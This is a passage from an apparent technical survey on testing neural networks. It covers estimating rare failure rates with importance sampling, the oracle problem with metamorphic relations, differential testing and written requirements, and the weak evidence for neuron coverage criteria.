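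If the tester also knows that one sign in 10,000 is snowy, multiplying 20% by 1/10,000 gives the correct failure rate. Importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events, works the same way. The tester samples difficult inputs more often than they occur and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. But a tester who photographs only snowy signs would miss any failures on clean signs and underestimate the rate, so the sampling has to leave some chance of picking every input that could fail.

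### Rare failures in trained agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much testing it takes to find failures separately from how much it takes to estimate how often they occur. They examined agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. One kind of agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the starting condition of each run, or episode, which was the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints.

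Random testing is slow because failures are rare. The median Humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply examples, so they trained this network on records of earlier versions from the same training run, which had failed more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

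They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling, choosing each starting condition with a probability proportional to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. This gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right. The search figures below are medians for five agents, with the range in brackets. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate.

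| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Finding one failure, directed search | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Estimating the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

For the median Humanoid agent, random testing would have taken 77 hours to find a fall, while directed search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Training had used just under 300,000 episodes, and developers who tested at random for fewer episodes than that could easily have concluded that the agent never fell.

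Even with the predictor, estimating the failure rate took far more testing than finding a failure. A single fall shows that the agent can fall, but an estimate has to account for all the ways it falls, in the right proportions. The extra testing can be worthwhile. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 Humanoid agents, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using importance sampling instead led to an agent more than three times as reliable.

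The researchers also tried replaying the starting conditions on which each agent had failed during training. This was often faster than random testing, but one Humanoid agent passed every replay and still fell when started from other positions. It had learned to handle the replayed starts, but the underlying fault remained.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the finished agent fails in the same sorts of situations as its weaker versions. If training removed all the early problems but left a different one, the predictor could steer the search away from the remaining problem. The estimate would then tend to be too low for any practical number of episodes. The assumption seems to have held for these two tasks, but it may not hold for a much more capable agent with a wider range of behaviour.

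These experiments involved no distribution shift to measure. The starting conditions all came from the distribution on which the researchers wanted the agents to perform, yet held-out episodes from that distribution would usually have missed the failures.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied the maze agents that matched human performance on average, and searched over the layout of the maze. According to Kohli and colleagues, the search could lower an agent's expected reward directly, without gradients, and it found mazes where the agent's probability of failure was close to 1.

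The agents still failed on simpler mazes made by removing many of the walls, so difficulty in the ordinary sense was not the cause. Other agents, some with very different network designs, also failed on the same mazes. Ruderman and colleagues suspected biases in the range of mazes used for training, which fits these shared failures better than a quirk of one network does. Some of the simplified mazes may have been unlike any that the training produced. If so, distribution shift contributed to these failures, though it did not contribute to the falls of the Humanoid agents.

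### Are failures a kind of distribution shift?

Some researchers would not separate the two subjects this way. Tambon and colleagues attribute most robustness problems to distribution shift and call adversarial attacks its most notorious example. Dunn and colleagues (2020) write that an attack can be seen as the worst-case shift among the changes the attacker is allowed to make. This view has some merit, because photographs with carefully calculated noise practically never occur in training data, and a network that receives a stream of them is working on a different distribution.

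The Humanoid agents are harder to fit into this view, since they fell from ordinary starting positions. Selecting the positions that led to falls is formally a shift, because it gives them a larger share than they had in training, just as a WILDS test set gives more weight to Africa. But by that reasoning any selection of inputs is a shift, even a single picture, and the term no longer distinguishes a change in the world from a choice by the tester.

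It seems more useful to ask whether someone could have specified the distribution without running the model. They could have specified data from another hospital or images with added fog this way, but not the set of inputs on which a particular network fails, which changes whenever developers retrain the network. ImageNet-A meets this criterion for DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the pictures, but not for the ResNet50s used to filter them.

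### Where the average becomes the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation connects the two kinds of evaluation mathematically. It is a method of training that minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a set U:

min_θ max_Q∈U E_(x,y)∼Q [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

A tester keeps the weights θ fixed, so only the maximisation remains. If U contains one distribution, the result is the average loss on that distribution, which is what a shift benchmark estimates. If U contains every distribution over valid inputs with correct labels, the maximum is the loss on the worst single input, because no average can exceed the largest value in it, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst input reaches that value. If the loss has an upper limit that no input reaches, distributions can still come arbitrarily close to it. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the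 maximum is 1 if a failing input exists and 0 if none does.

Between these extremes, U can contain all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Tambon and colleagues describe a common version that uses the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a network correctly classifies four equally likely pictures, whose nearest failing inputs lie at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2. Moving the probability of the first two pictures onto their nearest failing inputs shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of (0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.1, so the worst error rate within that distance is 50%. If each picture could instead move by at most 0.1, as with a bounded perturbation, only the first would fail and the rate would be 25%. At a Wasserstein distance of 0.8, all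 four can fail.

At a distance of only 0.01, the worst error rate is still 10%, because two fifths of the first picture's probability can move by 0.1. Any limit above zero gives a worst error rate above zero here, since some probability can always move to a failing input. The worst error rate is therefore zero only if no failing input exists, and otherwise its size depends on how close failing inputs lie to ordinary data.

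The maximum error rate is useful to a developer because it limits the error rate under every shift within the chosen distance. To use it, the developer has to know how far the data in use will be from the training data, which is rarely possible in advance. The maximum is also usually too hard to calculate exactly. Tambon and colleagues mention one approximation for training that replaces the limit on distance with a penalty, so that ordinary gradient methods can be used. A search for failures cannot replace this calculation, because it shows only that the maximum is at least as high as the error rate it has found.

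## How does a tester know the correct output?

A test fails when f(x) ≠ O(x), which assumes that the tester knows the correct output, O(x). Someone has already labeled each held-out picture, but the tester has to work out the correct output for a new one. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

Ben Braiek and Khomh note in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) that neural networks have no complete specification to check an output against. This makes it especially hard for a tester to know the correct output.

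Testers therefore use substitutes, which can flag a correct output as a failure (a false alarm) or accept a wrong output (a missed failure).

### Labels from people

The simplest oracle is the label a person gave to a held-out picture. These labels can reveal a fault only if one of the labelled pictures triggers it, and labelling more pictures is expensive. For some tasks, even experts struggle to label the inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects malicious software. A security professional often cannot tell whether a file is malicious without running it in isolation, which is too slow for a large collection.

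People also make labelling mistakes. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) examined ten portraits that people had labelled as showing glasses and wavy hair, but on which classifiers trained to recognise those features disagreed. One of the ten people wore no glasses and four did not have wavy hair. The researchers picked these portraits because of the disagreement, so labelling errors are probably much less common in the whole collection. But a tester who looks only at a model's apparent failures is selecting in a similar way, and will find more label errors among them than in the data as a whole.

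### Reusing the label of a similar input

Most test generators start from a labelled picture and change it in a way that should leave the label correct. In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues describe this with two functions. A perturbation function t takes a picture x and a parameter p and returns a new picture t(x, p). A similarity constraint d says which parameters are allowed, and it must satisfy the following condition for every picture x:

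if d(p) is true, then O(t(x, p)) = O(x)

If d(p) is true and f(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x), the new picture is a failing test. For a bounded perturbation, p lists the changes to the pixels, t(x, p) = x + p, and d(p) is true when ‖p‖ ≤ ε. For rotations, p is an angle and d limits its size.

This kind of oracle can detect only one type of error, an output that changes when it should have stayed the same. With a bounded perturbation, that means excessive sensitivity to small changes. If the correct answer changes but the network's output does not, the test passes even though the output is wrong.

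This can happen because d depends only on p, although the effect of a change depends on the picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. To find out how often small changes alter the true label, they matched each of 100 MNIST digits with the most similar digit of another class and used the match to alter the original within an l-infinity limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

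This happened for 21% of the altered digits with a limit of 0.3, and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, still within the 0.4 limit, it happened for 88%. People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain the result.

Formal verification has the same weakness. One of the classifiers had a proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make it depart from the original label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it proves the wrong property, one that requires the classifier to call some pictures a 3 when people see a 5.

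Such an oracle can also rank networks in the wrong order. On digits altered within a limit of 0.3 so that their correct label changed, a standard network agreed with people in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit agreed in none. Bounded-perturbation tests would have favoured the adversarially trained network.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one. A tester could then use it as an oracle, keeping one labelled example of each category and correctly classifying any new picture by finding the nearest example.

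The usual norms fall well short of this. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which a change of l-2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They also cite work in which a change of 16/255 under the l-infinity norm, a typical limit for ImageNet tests, made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet category.

### Relations between outputs

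A metamorphic relation says how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the idea to self-driving cars, gives the general form

p(g(i)) = h(p(i)) for every input i

where p is a correct program, g changes the input and h is the matching change in the output. Label preservation is the case in which h changes nothing. For a program that computes the sine, two relations are sin(−i) = −sin(i) and sin(i + 2π) = sin(i). A tester can check both without knowing the sine of any number.

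Each relation reveals only some faults. Suppose a programmer adds the term x³/3! instead of subtracting it. The faulty program satisfies the first relation for every input, because all its terms are odd powers of x. But it violates the second relation, because it returns 0 for an input of 0 and about 83 for an input of 2π.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (*DeepTest*, 2017) tested three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a competition held by Udacity, an online school. The networks use pictures from a car's camera to compute a steering angle. Tian and colleagues altered the pictures by adding fog or rain, blurring them, changing their brightness or contrast, or shifting, stretching and rotating them. The car should steer the same way in fog as in clear weather, so the simplest relation is that the angle for the altered picture equals the angle for the original.

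That relation is too strict, because a car can steer slightly more or less and still be safe. Tian and colleagues replaced it with

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original picture, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ, which sets the tolerance. This version compares the network's output with a human label instead of with another of the network's outputs, so it amounts to label preservation with a tolerance and works only for labelled pictures.

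The tolerance also grows with the network's own errors, so the least accurate network gets the easiest test. On a scale where 1 is the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees, Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for the most accurate network and 0.10 for the least accurate. With a λ of 5, the first can be wrong by up to √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees, and the second by up to √(5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.71, or almost 18 degrees.

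With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures. The researchers checked them by eye and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective and approximate. Of the 6,339 failures, 4,112 came from a single network in fog, so those may stem from very few faults. The total also depends heavily on the tolerance, λ. For simple alterations such as blurring, the tool reported 23,391 failures with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10. The researchers checked only the failures at λ = 5, so the 2% false-alarm rate applies only to that setting.

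Some alterations, such as a 30-degree rotation, do change the correct angle. To exclude these, Tian and colleagues counted failures from a simple alteration only if it left the network's mean squared error within 0.03 of its original value. But the error also rises when the correct angle stays the same and the network predicts it poorly. The rule cannot distinguish these two cases, so it may have excluded some of the networks' worst failures.

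True metamorphic relations are most useful when there are no labels. Space simulators, for instance, do not provide the correct label for each pixel, so *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* guides its search by how consistent the network's outputs are under geometric transformations. Retraining on the resulting images gave accuracy similar to that of a method that had the correct labels.

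### When a model is compared only with itself

Many tools report a failure whenever the model's answer to an altered input differs from its answer to the original. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) use this comparison in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, but they say it detects unstable decisions rather than definite errors.

If the alteration preserves the correct label and the model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong, and it may be the answer to the original. If the alteration has changed the label, both answers may be right. An ambiguous picture, say one halfway between an 8 and a 9, may have no single correct label. This is a real risk for the tool that Duan and colleagues built, because it moves each picture towards examples of other categories. If the model gives the same wrong answer twice, the oracle does not detect the error.

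*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how often such oracles err. The study collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all released in 2024 or earlier. Most relations require the answer to stay the same, for example after a paraphrase, but others require it to change. For example, if a model has identified an asymmetrical relationship between two people in a text, swapping them should reverse the answer. The models violated that relation in 80% of tests. Unlike a bounded perturbation, a relation like this can catch a model that fails to respond to a meaningful change.

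The original inputs had human labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with the truth:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. Depending on the task, the relation missed from about two thirds to almost nine tenths of the wrong original answers. These figures are for one relation at a time, and applying several to the same input would presumably miss fewer. The method's main benefit is in the 11% of tests where the original answer was right but the relation failed, because a labelled test of the original input alone would have found no error.

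Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be real failures. Some false alarms arose because the alteration had changed the input too much or too little. Comparing answers can also cause errors. Two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, so the researchers used a separate network to score their similarity. They set its threshold to catch 75% of the true failures in a trial sample, accepting that they would miss the rest.

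The difference between the 2% false alarm rate for the steering networks and the 40% rate here probably comes more from the tests than from the models. The steering tests had human labels and a wide tolerance, while most of the language tests had neither.

### Other models as the oracle

Differential testing runs several models built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Pei and colleagues reason that if one self-driving car turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tester doesn't need a label for that input or any similar one.

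A disagreement between two models does not show which one is wrong. Suppose the model under test is wrong on 2% of inputs, the comparison model is wrong on 10%, and they are never wrong on the same input. Then the model under test is wrong in only one disagreement out of six. With three or more models, the tester can take the majority answer as correct. Engineers have long used this idea for critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority.

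Voting works well if the versions make different mistakes, but recent studies have found that language models often make the same ones. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems. On 172 questions, or nearly 6%, all four gave the same wrong answer, so differential testing would have missed these errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Mistakes in the benchmarks' labels may explain part of that agreement, but if the pattern is real, disagreement becomes a weaker oracle as models improve.

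A majority vote can be less accurate than the model it is used to check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A tester who used the vote to check that model would therefore have marked correct answers wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

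*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checks tests for code by seeing whether several accepted programs agree, but treats the result as a measure of agreement, not correctness, because the programs may share defects.

### Written requirements

A tester who cannot specify the correct output for every input may still be able to state a requirement for some inputs. Mozumder and colleagues write requirements in the form "if precondition, then the network shall postcondition". For example, one requirement based on Virginia's traffic law is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. A generative model produces pictures that should satisfy the precondition, and a program checks whether the network's acceleration output is zero or less.

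This requirement is deliberately weaker than the law. It applies only at distances shorter than the legal minimum, and it forbids acceleration but doesn't require the car to brake. Every violation of the requirement should therefore violate the law, but a network can meet the requirement and still follow too closely. Another requirement is similarly loose. An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get one of ImageNet's 59 bird labels, so a network that labels an eagle as a hen still passes.

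A requirement can expose a mistake that several models share. Three ImageNet classifiers all failed on some generated pictures of insects, and their most common wrong answers were two flowers, cardoon and daisy. Differential testing could easily have missed these failures. However, one picture showed a moth on a daisy, and Mozumder and colleagues let the developer decide whether "daisy" is a fault in that case.

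They wrote 23 requirements for four data sets. In the main study, which covered 19 of these, tests produced failures for 17, and the researchers estimated that false alarms made up less than 11.5% of all tests for each requirement. False alarms can be a much larger share of the reported failures, as they were for the requirement that the car shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. About 11% of the tests for this requirement failed, but all 30 failures that the researchers examined were false alarms, because there was a vehicle within 10 metres and the network was not required to accelerate. The generative model had not learned the distance properly. After the researchers removed some misleading pictures from its training data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that was also a false alarm.

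The requirement can also be wrong. Another requirement is that the car shall decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network violated it often, but in the failures that the researchers examined, the light was too far down the road for a driver to have a reason to slow down yet. These pictures satisfied the precondition, so they did not count as false alarms. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres.

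Requirements also cover only what somebody has thought of and can put into words. The requirement "A castle under a clear sky shall get the label castle" would expose the classifier that relies on the weather, but whoever wrote it would already have to suspect that the sky matters.

### People as judges of generated tests

People can also judge the generated inputs. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human assessors, two for each picture. Automatic checkers were available, but they only measure whether a picture resembles the training data, and a picture that does can still have the wrong label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared such checkers with human judgement.

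Human checks become more important as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated pictures have the wrong label and the network gives the right answer for all 20, so the tests produce 20 false alarms. If the network also misclassifies 200 of the other pictures, false alarms make up 9% of the reported failures. If a better network misclassifies only 10 of the others, false alarms make up 67%. In an earlier human study, Riccio and Tonella similarly found that failing inputs generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one.

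People do not always agree on the correct label, and some inputs have none. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits by changing a few pixels, the people in their study did not reach a 70% majority on the label for 18 of 100 images. Judges may also have an interest in the result. In the studies of steering networks and written requirements, the researchers judged the failures their own tools had reported.

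In both studies, the judges looked only at reported failures, so they could find false alarms but not the failures that the oracle missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to label a random sample of the tests that the model passed. To show that the classifier with a proof was wrong, Tramèr and colleagues had to ask people about digits on which it had kept its original answer.

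## When has a network been tested enough?

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Tests cannot reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues used to try out DeepXplore, a single random input ran every line of code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Code coverage does not measure how much of a network's learned behavior has been tested, because that behavior is stored in the network's weights.

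An adequacy criterion for networks therefore has to count something other than lines of code. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria since 2017, but they still disagree about whether tests that score high on any of them find more faults.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead of lines. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the test set T covers:

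NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons)

That is the rule in the paper's text, but its printed formula requires the output to exceed t for every input, and the survey by Tambon and colleagues also uses this stricter version. Suppose a network has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and two test inputs produce the outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8). At least one input activates neurons 1, 3 and 4, so coverage is 75% by the rule in the text. Only neuron 3 is active on both inputs, so coverage is 25% by the formula. With the formula, an extra test could lower coverage but never raise it. That makes no sense for a measure of thoroughness, so the rule in the text is evidently the intended one.

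Pei and colleagues gave some evidence that neurons are worth counting. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, compared with 46 for pictures of different digits, so neuron coverage responds to what the pictures show. They also generated failing inputs with and without neuron coverage as an extra goal. Over three runs, adding the goal produced 10 to 14% fewer failing inputs, but these were 7 to 30% further from the original pictures. They took the greater distance as a sign of diversity, but they measured it from each failing input to its own original. The result therefore shows that the changes were larger, not necessarily that the failing inputs differed more from one another.

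Their main argument uses an imaginary network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a face for a car when both neurons are highly active, as with a clown. Random test pictures will rarely include a clown, so the fault stays hidden. This is a good argument against random testing, but neuron coverage does not solve the problem. An ordinary face activates one neuron and a red car activates the other, so a test set can reach 100% coverage without including a clown. Covering combinations of neurons would help, but 268 neurons form 35,778 pairs and have 2 to the power of 268 possible on-off patterns.

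### Finer ways to count

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) uses the term "structural coverage" for criteria that count parts of the network. Most of the early successors to neuron coverage are of this type. DeepGauge, published by Ma and colleagues in 2018, accounts for how strongly each neuron responds. It records the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training data and divides the range between them into k equal sections. Its k-multisection coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.

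Suppose each of the four neurons above ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 4. Neuron 1's outputs, 0.9 and 0.2, fall in two different sections, as do neuron 4's. Neurons 2 and 3 each stay within one section. The tests therefore reach 6 of 16 sections, or 37.5%, and look much less thorough by this measure than by neuron coverage, which was 75%.

DeepGauge also counts outputs outside the training range, on the theory that unusual outputs indicate unusual behaviour. Boundary coverage counts two regions for each neuron, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. The two inputs above reach none of the eight regions. A third input that pushed neuron 3 to 1.3 would reach one, for a boundary coverage of 12.5%. If the neurons replace negative results with zero, as most do, no input can push them below zero, and in this example boundary coverage can never exceed 50%. Strong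 activation coverage avoids that problem by counting only the upper regions.

Sun and colleagues (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding criterion for testing ordinary software, to neural networks. If a program brakes when the car is moving and there is an obstacle ahead, MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the two conditions can change the decision by itself. In a network, they treat the neurons of one layer as conditions and each neuron of the next layer as a decision. In one version, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if both neurons change sign between the two inputs and no other neuron in the earlier layer does.

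The toy network from the survey by Huang and colleagues can illustrate this. For the input (1, 2), its first hidden layer computes 6, −4 and 1, and the next layer computes 13, 13 and 3. For (2, 1), the results are 9, −2 and −1, then 18, 27 and −9. Only the third neuron in each layer has changed sign, so these two inputs cover one of the nine pairs. In a program, the other conditions would stay the same, but here the other neurons kept only their signs, and their values changed. The first neuron in the first layer rose from 6 to 9, which also helped push the third neuron in the next layer below zero. The number of pairs also grows quickly with layer size, reaching a million for two layers of 1,000 neurons.

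Surprise adequacy, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2019, compares a test input with the training data. In its distance-based version, a is the distance between the neuron outputs for the test input and those for the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training example to the nearest one of any other class. The input's surprise is a/b. Surprise coverage divides the range from zero to a chosen limit into equal buckets and counts how many contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, inputs with surprises of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.55 fill two buckets, for a coverage of 20%. By this measure, a good test set ranges from familiar inputs to very strange ones. The tester has to choose the limit, and if it is too high, the last buckets may be impossible to fill with valid inputs.

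### Why high coverage may mean little

About 25 random inputs can be enough to cover nearly every neuron in a small digit classifier. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which small test sets easily reached 100% coverage. A criterion that so few inputs can satisfy is useless for deciding when to stop testing. But in DeepXplore's experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test pictures covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. Most of the difference is probably due to the threshold a neuron's output must exceed to count as covered. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 for the DeepXplore figures, whereas with a threshold of zero any positive output is enough. Nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold, so a tester can make the same test set look nearly complete or far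 from complete by changing it.

The comparison with code has other flaws. A neuron whose output is below the threshold can still affect the prediction, whereas a line of code that does not run has no effect on a program's result. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add that code coverage depends on the assumption that inputs will all fail or all succeed if they cause the same code to run. Adversarial examples violate the equivalent assumption for networks, because two pictures that look identical can get different labels.

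Early experiments with coverage looked encouraging because adding adversarial examples to a test set usually raised its coverage on the newer criteria. Li and colleagues (2019) argued that this was misleading. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mostly to the adversarial methods that tools used to generate the inputs.

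Adversarial noise can make a network fail and can also push some of its neurons outside their training range, which raises the test set's coverage. Failures and coverage then rise together even if higher coverage does not make failures more likely. To separate the two effects, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, added adversarial noise to 1,000 pictures but kept it too weak to change any of the network's predictions. On a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, one kind of noise raised boundary coverage by 3.3 percentage points beyond what the training data had reached. The 10,000 ordinary test pictures did not raise it at all, even though the network got some of them wrong, so boundary coverage was measuring the noise rather than the failures.

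Adversarial examples raised plain neuron coverage less than test pictures did, the opposite of what was expected. On the same network, test pictures added 2.15 points, while adversarial examples made from the training pictures added 0.90 or 1.43 points, depending on the attack.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) asked whether neuron coverage is a good target when generating tests. They judged the generated inputs by how many defects they revealed, how natural they looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. This last measure, called output impartiality, is 1 if every class is predicted equally often and 0 if all the predictions are the same. If a tool alters every picture so that the network classifies it as a frog, it may produce many failures, but they will tend to be of one kind. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the study found that raising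 neuron coverage could make these properties worse, and it questioned whether coverage was a meaningful goal.

Coverage does not seem to indicate a robust network either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak relation between coverage and several measures of robustness. Other researchers found that retraining networks on inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make them more robust. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness. These results count less against coverage than those on natural failures, because a thorough test set should reveal whether a network is good or bad, and there is no obvious reason for its coverage to be higher when the network is robust.

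### Counting layers instead of neurons

Yuan and colleagues accept that the older criteria are poor but argue that the fault lies in treating each neuron as a separate unit. Neurons in a layer work together, so their criterion, NLC, measures how the outputs of a whole layer vary. For each pair of neurons in a layer, it calculates the covariance, which is large if the two outputs vary a lot and tend to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. NLC averages the absolute values of all these numbers within a layer and adds up the averages over the layers:

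NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) Σ_i Σ_j |cov_l(i, j)|

Here m_l is the number of neurons in layer l. If the four neurons in the earlier example make up one layer, each neuron's outputs on the two inputs differ from its average by 0.35, 0, 0.05 and 0.4 respectively. With only two inputs, the absolute covariances add up to (0.35 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.4)² = 0.64, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of 0.04. The criterion needs no threshold, but it also has no maximum, so a tester can't judge from a score of 0.04 how much testing is left.

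To compare the criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose ranking by diversity was known in advance. One contained the 10,000 real test pictures of CIFAR-10. The others each contained 10,000 or 100,000 copies of just 100 of these pictures, with random noise added. A good measure of diversity should give the real pictures the highest score. The figures below show how much each set added to the training data's coverage of ResNet50, in percentage points except for NLC.

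| Criterion | 10,000 real pictures | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 4.54 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Boundary coverage | 0 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The three older criteria rank the real pictures last. A tester who relied on them could improve the score by adding noise to a handful of pictures. NLC gets the order right, but it also rose about ninefold when the number of noisy copies increased tenfold, so quantity still affects it.

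NLC also scored adversarial examples above the ordinary test pictures, and it did not make boundary coverage's mistake on the harmless noise. This is good evidence that it measures more than distance from the training data. But all the failures in this comparison came from adversarial attacks, so the experiment does not address Li and colleagues' objection, which concerned natural failures.

### Looking at the inputs instead

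Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested natural failures directly, and compared coverage with a measure that ignores the network altogether. They describe each test picture by the outputs of VGG-16, a standard image classifier that need not have anything to do with the model under test. These features form the rows of a matrix V, and the geometric diversity of a test set S is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second picture's features are instead (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first picture's, the determinant falls to 0.36. For two identical pictures it is 0, so a tester has to remove duplicates first. The set also cannot contain more pictures than there are features.

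The study used six combinations of a small image classifier and a data set. For each combination, the researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures. They scored each set by geometric diversity and seven kinds of coverage, then counted the faults it revealed. A fault was a cluster of similar misclassified pictures, as in the later *CAFD*.

They checked the clusters by retraining two networks on 85% of the pictures in one cluster and testing them on the rest. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining pictures right on average, but only 28% and 30% of the pictures in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect partly separate problems, though repairing one often helped with others.

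With six combinations and five sizes, each measure had 30 chances to show a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage (neurons that are ever among the k most active in their layer) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
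| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

The coverage criteria succeeded in 18 of 210 cases. Chance alone would produce about five, so a weak relation may exist in some settings, but testers could not depend on it.

Geometric diversity was far more consistent, but it was not strongly related to the number of faults revealed. In four of the six combinations, the rank correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree completely. With a correlation of about 0.3, the more diverse of two random sets of the same size would reveal more faults only about 60% of the time. The effect might be larger for sets deliberately chosen to be diverse, since random sets probably don't differ much in diversity, but this study did not test that.

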